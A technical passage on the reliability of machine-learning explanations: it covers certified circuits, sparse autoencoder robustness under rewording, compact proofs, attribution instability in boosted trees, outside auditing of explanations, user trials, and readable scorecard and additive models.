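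The patching guarantee has a similar problem. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages passed in 33 to 63 per cent of cases. The proved circuits for the colour photographs took 90 minutes each and kept 66 of the 72 filters on average. The circuits found with zeros and averages were almost as large, at about 65 and 64 filters, so the proof does not explain the proved circuits' size.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

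A circuit can also depend on which examples the researcher happened to choose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite earlier work in which rewording the prompts markedly changed the circuit that a search found for the same behaviour. Their remedy works with any search program:

1. Take a set of examples of one behaviour, such as photographs of crocodiles. Delete each example with probability 0.6, and run the search on the rest.
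2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if the counts show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the search selects it more than 95 per cent of the time. Exclude it if the search selects it less than 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The certificate concerns edits to the examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one of them. Let p be the probability of deleting an example. If someone edits r examples, the random deletions remove every trace of the edits with probability pʳ, and the search then sees the same data as before. The chance of selecting a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above a threshold τ, it stays above one half as long as

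τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

Solving for r gives the formula in the paper, rounded down to a whole number:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

When τ is 0.95 and p is 0.6, r is 1, so the certificate covers only one edit. To cover five edits at the same threshold, the program would have to delete about 89 per cent of the examples in every run. This is feasible only with many examples. With larger sets, Anani and colleagues certify up to 59 edits.

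The formula guarantees only that most runs would still select a certified filter after an edit, so the edit cannot turn a certified inclusion into a certified exclusion. The paper describes a stronger guarantee, that the certified circuit does not change at all, which the formula does not support. Suppose the search selects a certain filter unless one particular photograph is present. Without that photograph, it selects the filter every time, so the filter is certified. Adding the photograph lowers the selection rate to 60 per cent, so the method would abstain and the filter would drop out of the circuit.

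The certificate also does not show that the circuit matches the network, because a search that always selected the same wrong components would receive the strongest possible certificate.

Anani and colleagues test the match by setting everything outside the circuit to zero and measuring accuracy. The full ResNet-101, an image network, scored 78 per cent. Certified circuits kept 34 per cent of its channels and recognised their own class in 95 per cent of the test photographs. Uncertified circuits reached 83 per cent at best and kept 70 per cent of the channels.

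On a set of unusually hard photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time, while the network they came from was right 7 per cent of the time. For an explanation, this gap is a warning sign, because a circuit that matched the network would have made the same mistakes. A crocodile circuit is tested only on photographs of crocodiles, so it would score 100 per cent even if it answered "crocodile" to everything.

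The results for GPT-2 Small, a language model, are better evidence. On three tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, the network and both kinds of circuit were correct every time, but the certified circuits used 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than the uncertified ones. Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion rate and the threshold for each task and reported the best result, so a user who fixed these settings in advance might see a smaller gain. The program takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because it reuses results between runs.

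### Replacement models under rewording

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how well published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for models from five families hold up when the text is reworded. Attribution graphs use these tools as replacements for parts of the network.

In each sentence, they picked an ambiguous word and reworded the text before it. The rewordings ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to a full rephrasing by a language model. They recorded the activations at the chosen word for every rewording and took the smallest box that contained them all. A program then searched the box for the point whose 20 strongest features overlapped least with those of the original sentence. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The table gives the average overlap at each model's worst layer.

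| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means the two lists share eight or nine of their 20 features, and 0.05 means they share about two. So the labels a reader sees could change almost completely even though the sentence keeps its meaning.

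These figures describe the worst point in a box, and there may be no sentence that produces that point. If two rewordings produce the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which neither rewording produces. With hundreds of activations, nearly all of the box lies away from the recorded sentences. The overlap for a typical rewording is probably higher.

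Features can be stable and still wrong, so Ladner and Althoff also use a verifier to bound the replacement's error. For an autoencoder, which should reproduce its input h, they look for the smallest δ such that

| h − autoencoder(h) | ≤ δ for every activation, at every point h in the box

Verifying a transcoder means comparing its output with that of the MLP block it replaces. Finding the exact smallest δ that bounds the difference is usually infeasible, but it can be estimated from both sides. A search for inputs with large errors gives a lower bound on δ, and the verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rise in the later layers, so the error itself grows and the increase is not just caused by an overly cautious verifier.

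They then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with verification-aware training, which reduces the error at individual points, as ordinary training does, but also penalises the size of the whole set of errors that could occur in the box. This cut the certified limit on the error by about 90 per cent, but the median limit was still about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 800. In a typical box, no activation moves more than 0.69 from the centre. The proof therefore allows errors far larger than the changes that rewording causes in the activations the autoencoder is supposed to reproduce.

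Of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. The retrained autoencoder has only about 14 active features on an average sentence, so its top 20 usually includes some inactive ones.

Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. Its prediction of the next token changed for 21 per cent of the mildest rewordings, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the model's fragility is a reasonable explanation for why so few features were kept. The 21 per cent figure only partly supports this conclusion, because it doesn't show whether the internal computation stayed the same in the other 79 per cent. To tell how much of the instability comes from the model, they would need a language model that is provably stable under rewording.

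### From a mechanism to a bound on the whole model

The proofs so far check a circuit or a replacement near particular inputs. A compact proof instead uses an explanation of the mechanism to prove something about the model's performance on every input.

Suppose a small network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs would give its exact accuracy. A researcher who has looked inside the network believes that it gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies whichever number gets the most attention. For simplicity, we assume that the attention on a number depends only on how large it is.

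The proof takes two steps:

1. For each pair of different numbers, check that the larger gets at least nine times as much attention as the smaller. There are 2,016 pairs. If they all pass, the largest of any four numbers gets at least 9/12, or 75 per cent, of the attention.
2. For each of the 64 numbers, check that the network outputs it whenever it gets at least 75 per cent of the attention, even if the rest goes to the worst possible numbers.

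These 2,080 checks replace 16.8 million runs. If they all pass, the network is right on every input. If only the pair 62 and 63 fails, the proof has to count every input that contains both numbers as a possible mistake. There are 47,630 of those, so the proof guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 99.7 per cent, though the network may well get them all right.

The proof turns an account of internal features into a model-level guarantee and also tests how good that account is. The bound will be weak if the explanation is wrong, and the proof will save few checks if the explanation is vague. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism,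 and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof must assume that these errors all push the output in the wrong direction at once, so the bound can become useless even if they mostly cancel in practice. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues have since applied the method to small networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group.

A bound of this kind applies to average performance over a known set of inputs. For a network that finds the largest number, the inputs are known and each has a correct answer. Nobody has similarly defined a correct answer for every prompt a language model could receive.

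### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation can match a network perfectly. In the XOR network, 16 of the 64 possible circuits compute x2 on every input. Five of the 16 are subset-minimal, namely v1 alone and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5, and no component belongs to all five. All five would pass verification, yet they describe different computations. For example, v1 passes x2 on, while the pair v2 and v4 recovers it by cancelling x1.

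Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which computation the network uses. The smallest circuit contains only v1, but switching off v2 in the full network changes the output whenever x1 is 1. A stricter patching test does pick out one circuit here. It requires the circuit to match the network under every mixture of values, including mixtures that no input produces, so leaving out any of v1 to v5 could flip the output. The resulting circuit contains all five. This answer is unique but explains little, since it leaves out only v6, which never affects the output.

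In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues tested whether explanations are unique by listing every candidate explanation for small networks trained on yes/no functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Listing every candidate is infeasible for a large network, but a large network has many more components to combine, so there is little reason to expect its circuits to be unique.

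A proved circuit is therefore like a sufficient reason. Its components are enough to produce the behaviour in this region, but other components might be enough too. Disabling one proved circuit may not remove the behaviour, so a developer who wants to remove it has to test the network again afterwards.

### The distance to current models

Hadad and colleagues proved circuits for networks with up to roughly 270,000 parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model from December 2024, has 671 billion, more than two million times as many. Leading verifiers can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but attention makes language models harder to verify. More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap, because exact verification is NP-hard even for simple networks.

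Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, which lets them handle models closer in size to current ones. They obtained bounds for Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features per layer, and for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Verification took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. The method does not yet cover cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

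The proofs for single layers also don't combine into a proof for the whole model. The box at each layer comes from a sample of rewordings, so a rewording outside the sample may fall outside the box. To connect the layers, the verifier would have to show that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next one. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for that. Larger boxes make the bounds much worse. The retrained autoencoder's median certified error was about 95 with boxes that extend 0.1 in every direction, and about 18,000 with boxes that extend 0.5.

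The method of Anani and colleagues avoids this problem because it never calls a verifier. It only has to run the search many times, so it should work on any model the search can handle, although the largest language model they tried was GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. A developer can therefore get a certificate for a much larger model than a verifier can handle, but the certificate covers changes to her examples, not the match between the circuit and the model.

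## Checking stability, honesty and usefulness before reliance

When an organisation cannot obtain a proof, it can still test its explanations before relying on them. The table lists six checks in the order it might run them.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model and explain the same decisions again | The main reason for a refusal changes although the model is no more or less accurate |
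| Change the input or the explanation slightly | A few extra features reverse the prediction, or faint noise reorders the scores |
| Explain the decision with a second method | Two methods imply different answers to the same question about the model |
| Explain a model with known workings | An input that the model ignores gets a high score |
| Let an outsider compare explanations with other people's decisions | People covered by the explanation got a different decision |
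| Try the explanations on the people who will use them | They become more confident but no better at spotting the model's mistakes |

### Retraining the model

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from an applicant's salary and the monthly deposits in her bank account. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Repayment depends equally on both:

repayment = (salary + deposits) / 2 + noise

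If the noise also has a variance of 1, the best possible model has a mean squared error of 1. A model that uses only salary has an error of 1.025, and so does one that uses only deposits. A test on a few hundred applicants could easily miss the difference between 1 and 1.025, so the lender could end up with either of these models. Yet one model's explanations would attribute its predictions entirely to salary, and the other's entirely to deposits.

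Boosted trees tend to exaggerate such accidents. The first tree splits on whichever input happens to reduce the error more in its random sample of applicants. Later trees fit the remaining errors, which the other input does less to reduce. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate that the input chosen first should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation, or about ten times as many for a correlation of 0.95. In their experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, so the formula correctly predicts which input gets more splits but greatly overstates how many more. In a random forest each tree grows independently, so these accidents mostly cancel out.

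To run the check, a developer retrains the model at least 20 times and counts how often each pair of features changes order. Changing only the random seed may not be enough. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produced the same ranking in all 50 runs when it used every row and column of the data for each tree. A developer could mistake this for stability, so she should also vary which applicants are in the training data.

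### The claim that no ranking can pass

Caraker and colleagues claim that no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher score in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it leaves no two features tied.

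The proof assumes that training can produce one model in which salary scores higher than deposits and another in which deposits score higher. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say salary above deposits. If the ranking is stable, it is the same for the second model, where it is unfaithful.

The proof is valid, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But it shows little more than that one fixed list can't agree with two models that disagree. A list faithful to both models would have to put salary above deposits and deposits above salary, and a tie would be unfaithful to both. The proof therefore doesn't need completeness, and the claim that a ranking can have any two of the three properties is wrong under these definitions. Ties help only if "faithful" means never contradicting the model, a weaker meaning that Caraker and colleagues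 switch to when they recommend ties.

Lean also can't check whether real models satisfy the assumption. Correlation between features isn't enough to ensure that they do, because the features' order is left to chance only if they are also similarly useful. In loan data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much to the predictions.

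Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5. In 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, there was at least one pair that three or more of the models ranked in the opposite order to the rest. The introduction to the paper states that the most important feature changes in 68 per cent of the datasets, but the survey did not measure this. The pair could be anywhere in the ranking, including among features that hardly matter. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could change order. Such a pair appeared in 35 per cent of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent of the rest.

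They call 68 per cent a conservative figure because 20 models can miss real instability, but they put the chance of detecting it at about 60 per cent in one passage and 32 per cent in another. The opposite error is also possible, because a pair that changes order in only 5 per cent of models has about a 7.5 per cent chance of doing so in three or more out of 20. With ten such pairs, if they vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches that threshold is more than half.

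The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and it misdescribes earlier work. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with both completeness and linearity cannot guarantee better answers than guessing to certain questions about a model, as *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) correctly reports. The preprint's introduction instead says they proved that the two properties cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. The introduction also suggests that income and the debt-to-income ratio could swap places in about half of retrained credit models. In the preprint's own simulated credit data, where the two had a correlation of 0.99, they swapped in 8 per cent. These problems don't affect the short proof, but they are a good reason to trust the individual experiments more than the headline claims.

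The experiment most relevant to refusal notices simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 applicants refused, the top reason depended on which of 25 models supplied the explanation. Because the five inputs were nearly interchangeable, this is an unusually hard case, and a real lender's figure could be much lower. A lender can measure its own figure by running the same test on its own model.

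### Averaging over models, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to average the scores from many models. In simulated data, correlated pairs changed order 16 to 19 per cent of the time with single models and 3 to 4 per cent with averages over 25 models. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5 per cent, the number of models M has to be at least

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the two features' average scores and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. If the gap is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of σ, as for the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the formula asks for about 120.

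If two features are interchangeable, the gap between them is zero and adding more models won't settle their order, so the result should be reported as a tie. A simple rule is to report a tie unless the average gap exceeds 1.96 σ/√M. Caraker and colleagues tested a similar method that ranks two features only when their confidence intervals don't overlap. The method cut changes of order to between 0.2 and 3 per cent, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

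Averaging can also make the explanation unfaithful to the model in use. Caraker and colleagues recommend the averaged ranking as a defensible basis for credit refusal notices, but only one model refused the applicant. If that model uses salary and not deposits, a notice that lists both as equal reasons would include a factor the lender never considered. American law requires the notice to give the actual reasons. The averaged ranking suits a scientist who wants to know which features tend to matter, but a lender has to explain the model it used. The lender could add that another training run might have produced a different reason.

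The lender could instead base its decisions on the average output of all 25 models. Because SHAP is linear, the scores for the averaged model are the averages of the 25 models' scores. The explanation is then steadier and still describes the model in use, but the lender has to run 25 models for every applicant.

### Perturbing the input or the explanation

The next check keeps the model fixed. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a loggerhead turtle. LIME picked out parts of the picture that were enough for an image network to recognise the turtle with everything else masked. Uncovering just three more parts changed the network's answer to "coral reef".

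An explanation is stable up to radius r if uncovering any r or fewer extra features leaves the prediction unchanged. In the loan example, masking a fact sets it to 0. For the applicant who has all three facts, the explanation "income and low debt" is stable, because the lender approves her with or without the credit history. The explanation "income" has a radius of 0, because uncovering her low debt turns a refusal into an approval. This test is weaker than the one for a sufficient reason, because each extra feature can take only the applicant's own value or the masked value. Even so, a LIME explanation that Jin and colleagues use to illustrate the test was stable only up to a radius of 2.

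With 100 masked features, there are 166,751 ways to uncover up to three of them, so Jin and colleagues test a random sample. They call the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged the stability rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also limited the sampling error of SHAP scores, 150 additions are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. If none of the sampled additions changes the prediction, a different formula gives the number N needed:

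N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Here ε is the largest share of all additions that could change the prediction, and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. For example, if 299 tested additions leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of all additions would change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying "hard" stability, although it allows a few exceptions, which hard stability does not.

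Those exceptions could be the ones that matter most. When up to three of 100 features can be added, 97 per cent of the possible additions contain exactly three. If adding any one feature reversed the prediction, but adding two or three never did, the stability rate would still be above 99.9 per cent. A developer should therefore measure the rate for one extra feature first, then for exactly two, and so on.

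A different kind of certificate covers small changes to the input itself. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and recompute the attribution each time. If a pixel is among the top-scoring ones in more than a share τ of the runs, they certify it as important. If it is outside them in more than a share τ, they certify it as unimportant, and otherwise they abstain. With high confidence, a certified label then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

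R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹, which comes from the normal distribution, is 0.67 when τ is 0.75. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of strength 0.15 would give a radius of about 0.1. That would allow a single colour value in one pixel to change by 0.1, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour image to change by about a fifteenth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the network less accurate, and a higher τ leaves more pixels without a certificate.

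The certificate applies to the map averaged over noisy copies, not to the original attribution. Like the same group's certificates for circuits, it doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

### Comparing methods and planting known answers

Günther and colleagues cite studies from 2022 in which different explanation methods often gave widely different results. Such a disagreement is a failure only if the methods measure the same thing. For the applicant with all three facts, SHAP gave low debt a score of 1/12, while changing her debts alone had no effect on the decision. Both results are correct because they measure different things. Before comparing two methods, a developer should therefore write down what each result implies about the model's behaviour. If one implies that lower debts would have reversed a refusal and the other that they would not, the developer can rerun the model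 with lower debts to see which is right.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because methods can fail in the same way. SHAP and Integrated Gradients each gave income the same score in two models that responded in opposite ways to an increase in income. A developer learns more by pairing SHAP with a method that works differently, such as a search for a sufficient reason.

Nobody knows in advance the right explanation for a complex model, so the next check uses models with known workings. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP recovers the coefficients of a linear model, and so does LIME. They consider these results reassuring but beside the point, because people need explanations most when the model is complex. A better set of tests would include the situations in which explanations tend to go wrong:

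- an interaction, as in the loan rule
- an input that only corrects another input, like the weight of the glass in the jam model
- an exact copy of an important input
- a column of random numbers that the model never reads

The developer has to decide what counts as a correct answer before running the tests. For example, whether the weight of the glass should get a score depends on the question. She should also write the test models by hand where possible, because a network trained on data from the loan rule may have learnt something else, and an explanation that looks wrong could then accurately describe what it learnt.

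The formula from Jin and colleagues' certificate also applies here. If a method passes 299 out of 299 randomly generated tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it will fail at most 1 per cent of tests generated in the same way. This result doesn't extend to kinds of models that the tests left out.

### Auditing from outside

An applicant can't run any of these checks, because she has neither the model nor its training data. She may not want to rely on the lender's tests, since providers can supply misleading explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could check the explanations by pooling the information the provider has given them. Their auditor, perhaps a consumer group, receives the data, decision and explanation for each applicant in a random sample. It can't choose the applicants or run the model.

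For this audit, an explanation has to consist of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that claims to reproduce the model's decisions there. An example is "we refuse everyone with an income between $20,000 and $25,000 and debts over $10,000". The auditor looks for other applicants in the region and checks whether they got the decision that the rule predicts. If f is the model, g the rule and R the region, the rule's error is

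P[ g(z) ≠ f(z), given that z is in R ]

for a random applicant z. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 0.1, and estimates what share of all explanations have an error of at least γ.

This works only if each region contains enough people. If one applicant in 1,000 fits the description, a file of 10,000 applicants will contain about ten. If only one in a billion does, the file will almost certainly contain nobody else, and the auditor can't test the explanation. In the extreme case, a region that contains only the applicant passes every test, but she learns nothing from it except the decision.

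Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With far fewer, any auditor will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also describe an audit that succeeds with a number of applicants of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

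leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the tolerance, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share. If each region contains at least 1 per cent of the population, and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term is already a million.

Regions tend to contain a smaller share of the population as the number of features grows. Suppose a region covers half the range of every feature, and the features are independent and evenly spread. The region contains a quarter of the population if there are two features, one person in 1,024 if there are ten, and fewer than one in a billion if there are thirty.

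Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove an even steeper decline for a constructed example with three nested spheres. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in another. Suppose a linear rule explains the classification of a point on the outer sphere and applies in a ball around that point. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With thirty features, that limit is about one person in 69 trillion.

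They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is too strong, because their own method works when the regions are large, and they accept that it could work for small tables of data. Real features are also correlated, which can put many more people in a region than if the features were independent. For images, which have thousands of pixels, their conclusion is much harder to dispute.

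The framework doesn't cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region or rule a SHAP score stands for. A score for one applicant doesn't predict anyone else's decision, so a consumer group can't check SHAP scores in this way. A regulator could require each explanation to state which applicants it covers and how many there are. The provider would then be vouching for the explanation throughout that region, as Günther and colleagues suggest. The lender that hid its discrimination behind true statements could still pass the audit, so passing would not be enough.

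Auditing is much easier if the auditor can choose the inputs and the provider answers honestly. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, such as age. If the model is linear and the provider returns the nearest input that gets the other decision, one query is enough. Suppose the lender approves when

3 × income − 4 × debt ≥ 5

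with every feature measured as a deviation from its average. For an applicant who is average in everything, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 0.6, a debt of −0.8 and the same age. The shortest way across a linear boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so an unchanged age means that age has a weight of zero.

Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. One kind gives a box around the applicant within which the decision never changes. Such a box may save no queries in the worst case, but in an experiment with census data, typical boxes more than halved the number needed to learn a linear model. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that led to each decision as its explanation. Their auditor needed an average of 11 queries to discover that a tree trained on census data used gender, compared with 248 when testing at random without explanations.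 For the deepest tree trained on credit data, it needed 54 instead of 905.

These savings disappear if the auditor also has to check the explanations. Estimating a box's accuracy to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 samples. The auditor could instead test random pairs of applicants who differ only in age. With 299 pairs, she has a 95 per cent chance of catching a model in which age changes the decision for 1 per cent of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend that an auditor who doubts the provider's honesty ignore such boxes and test the model directly. She also has to be sure that the answers come from the model in use, and they suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model to ensure this. A regulator that can demand access is therefore in a much better position than any number of customers comparing their letters.

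### Testing with the people who decide

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Martens and colleagues describe a refused applicant who gets a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. They also warn that a convincing explanation can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, especially if it agrees with what she already believes. Their article is a commentary without measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens. An organisation can run a controlled trial to measure this effect in its own system.

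In such a trial, the lender would use past cases with known outcomes and randomly assign its loan officers to three groups. One group decides alone, another sees the model's recommendation, and the third sees the recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the explanation. The lender should also ask the officers how confident they are and keep those answers separate from the results.

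Overall accuracy can be misleading here. In an invented example, the model is right in 80 per cent of cases. Without explanations, the officers follow it 70 per cent of the time, regardless of whether it is right. With explanations, they follow it 85 per cent of the time, again regardless of whether it is right. Their accuracy rises from 62 to 71 per cent, but they now catch only 15 per cent of the model's mistakes instead of 30 per cent, and they would have reached 80 per cent accuracy by always following it. The explanations have made the officers more likely to follow the model, but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The lender should therefore report separately how often officers follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

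Separate figures require a larger trial. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 15 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group must judge about 118 cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong in a fifth of cases, each group needs about 590 cases in total. It needs more if each officer judges many cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A pilot in which twelve officers per group judge 20 cases each would include only about 48 of the model's mistakes per group.

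For applicants, a better test is whether they can predict what the model would do. The lender shows them an explanation, asks whether certain changes would lead to approval, and compares their answers with the model's decisions. The low earner who believed paying off her debts would get her the loan would fail this test.

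## Designing models whose explanations agree at every level

Every explanation tested so far came from a procedure run on a finished model, so someone had to show that the explanation matched the model. A developer can avoid much of this checking by building the model from parts that people can read. Each part then explains one feature, the full set of parts is the model, and the values of the parts for one person explain the model's decision about her.

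Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that an explanation made afterwards can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it matched the model in every respect, the developer could use it instead, and there would be no black box left to explain. This is a good argument against presenting simple models as faithful imitations of complex ones. It doesn't apply to a sufficient reason, which is a single claim about the model that a verifier can prove. But a few proved reasons don't describe the whole model, so the levels still have to be connected.

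### One table, three explanations

Here is a lender's scorecard with invented numbers. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone with 50 or more.

| Feature | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | under $30,000: 0 | $30,000 to $59,999: 20 | $60,000 or more: 35 |
| Debt | over $20,000: 0 | $10,000 to $20,000: 15 | under $10,000: 25 |
| Credit history | under 2 years: 0 | 2 to 7 years: 10 | over 7 years: 20 |

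Each row is a feature-level explanation, which we could draw as a curve with two steps. The three curves and the cut-off are the whole model. An applicant who earns $45,000, owes $15,000 and has one year of credit history gets 20 + 15 + 0 = 35 points. These three terms are the decision-level explanation of her score, which is 15 points short of the cut-off.

The other kinds of explanation can be calculated by simple arithmetic. Suppose the average applicant gets 22 points for income, 12 for debt and 11 for history. Subtracting these averages from her points gives SHAP scores of −2, 3 and −11. Either a higher income band or more than seven years of history would be enough for approval. Paying off her debt would put her in the best debt band but bring her only to 45 points, short of the 50 she needs, so her income and history together are a sufficient reason for the refusal.

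The two lenders from the earlier sections also fit this format. A high income earns 2 points, and low debt and a long history earn 1 each. A cut-off of 3 reproduces the first lender, which always requires a high income. A cut-off of 2 reproduces the second, which also accepts low debt and a long history instead. Scorecards can distinguish these lenders where SHAP summaries could not, but only if they include the cut-offs, since the points are the same for both.

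### Additive models and the pneumonia case

A generalized additive model replaces the bands with curves that a program learns from data:

score = constant + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

When the model predicts a probability, the score is usually the logarithm of the odds. The terms then add up exactly on that scale, but not as percentages. A term of −0.7 roughly halves the odds, which lowers a risk of 50 per cent to 33 per cent and a risk of 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. A decision-level explanation should therefore report the terms as log-odds and give the final probability separately.

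The best-known case for readable models comes from a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. It was meant to help a hospital decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) reports that the model gave a patient who died a higher risk score than a patient who survived about 86 per cent of the time. But it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and so fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

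The asthma term was a faithful explanation of an accurate model, so testing faithfulness or accuracy on past patients would not have caught the problem. Somebody had to see the term and know that asthma made no medical sense as a reason to send a patient home. Because the model was additive, its developers could remove the association before anyone used the model. Removing a term corrects the feature explanation, the model and all later decisions together.

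Setting a term to zero doesn't make it correct. An asthma patient who gets no extra care may well have a higher risk than other patients, and the developer can't tell how much higher from records of patients who all received extra care. Other inputs, such as a patient's regular medicines, may carry the same information as the asthma column, so if the developer retrained the model without that column, the curves for those inputs could take over part of the removed effect. The developer therefore has to check both the edited curve and the predictions for asthma patients after the edit.

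Rule lists offer another readable format. The first lender's rule becomes:

1. If income is low, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is low, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the credit history is long, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Sankaran calls a model simulatable if a person can work out its predictions by hand, which here means answering at most three questions. In a falling rule list, the estimated risk also drops from each rule to the next, so a doctor reading from the top sees the rules for the highest-risk patients first.

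The levels connect less neatly in a rule list than in a scorecard. The third rule approves an applicant with a high income, heavy debts and a long history. The path to her approval includes her heavy debts because she had to fail the second rule to reach the third, so a reader could conclude that the debts helped her. The path is a sufficient reason but not a minimal one, and the lender should run the deletion algorithm on it before sending it to her. The list also has no single line showing how debt affects decisions, because debt matters only for applicants with a high income.

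### What readable models cost

Guidotti and colleagues write that developers today often have to choose between readable models with limited performance and more accurate black boxes. However, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An additive model may still be less accurate than the best black box on a given lender's data, which the lender can check by training both. Guidotti and colleagues recommend comparing equally accurate models and choosing one that is also readable and ethically acceptable.

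How much accuracy a scorecard loses depends on the interactions in the data. For example, a scorecard that assigns points to single features can't express an insurer's rule of flagging large claims with exactly one missing document. If one missing document is enough to bring a large claim up to the cut-off, each missing document must add points. The scorecard would therefore also flag large claims with two missing documents, which the rule does not.

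The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of features. A model of bicycle rentals, for example, could have a grid with one value for each combination of hour and type of day. The decision-level terms still add up exactly, but the feature-level explanation of the hour is now a curve plus a grid. Thirty features have 435 possible pairs, so a developer has to limit how many the model uses. She also has to specify how the model divides effects between curves and grids, as in a functional decomposition, because she could move part of a grid into the curves without changing any prediction.

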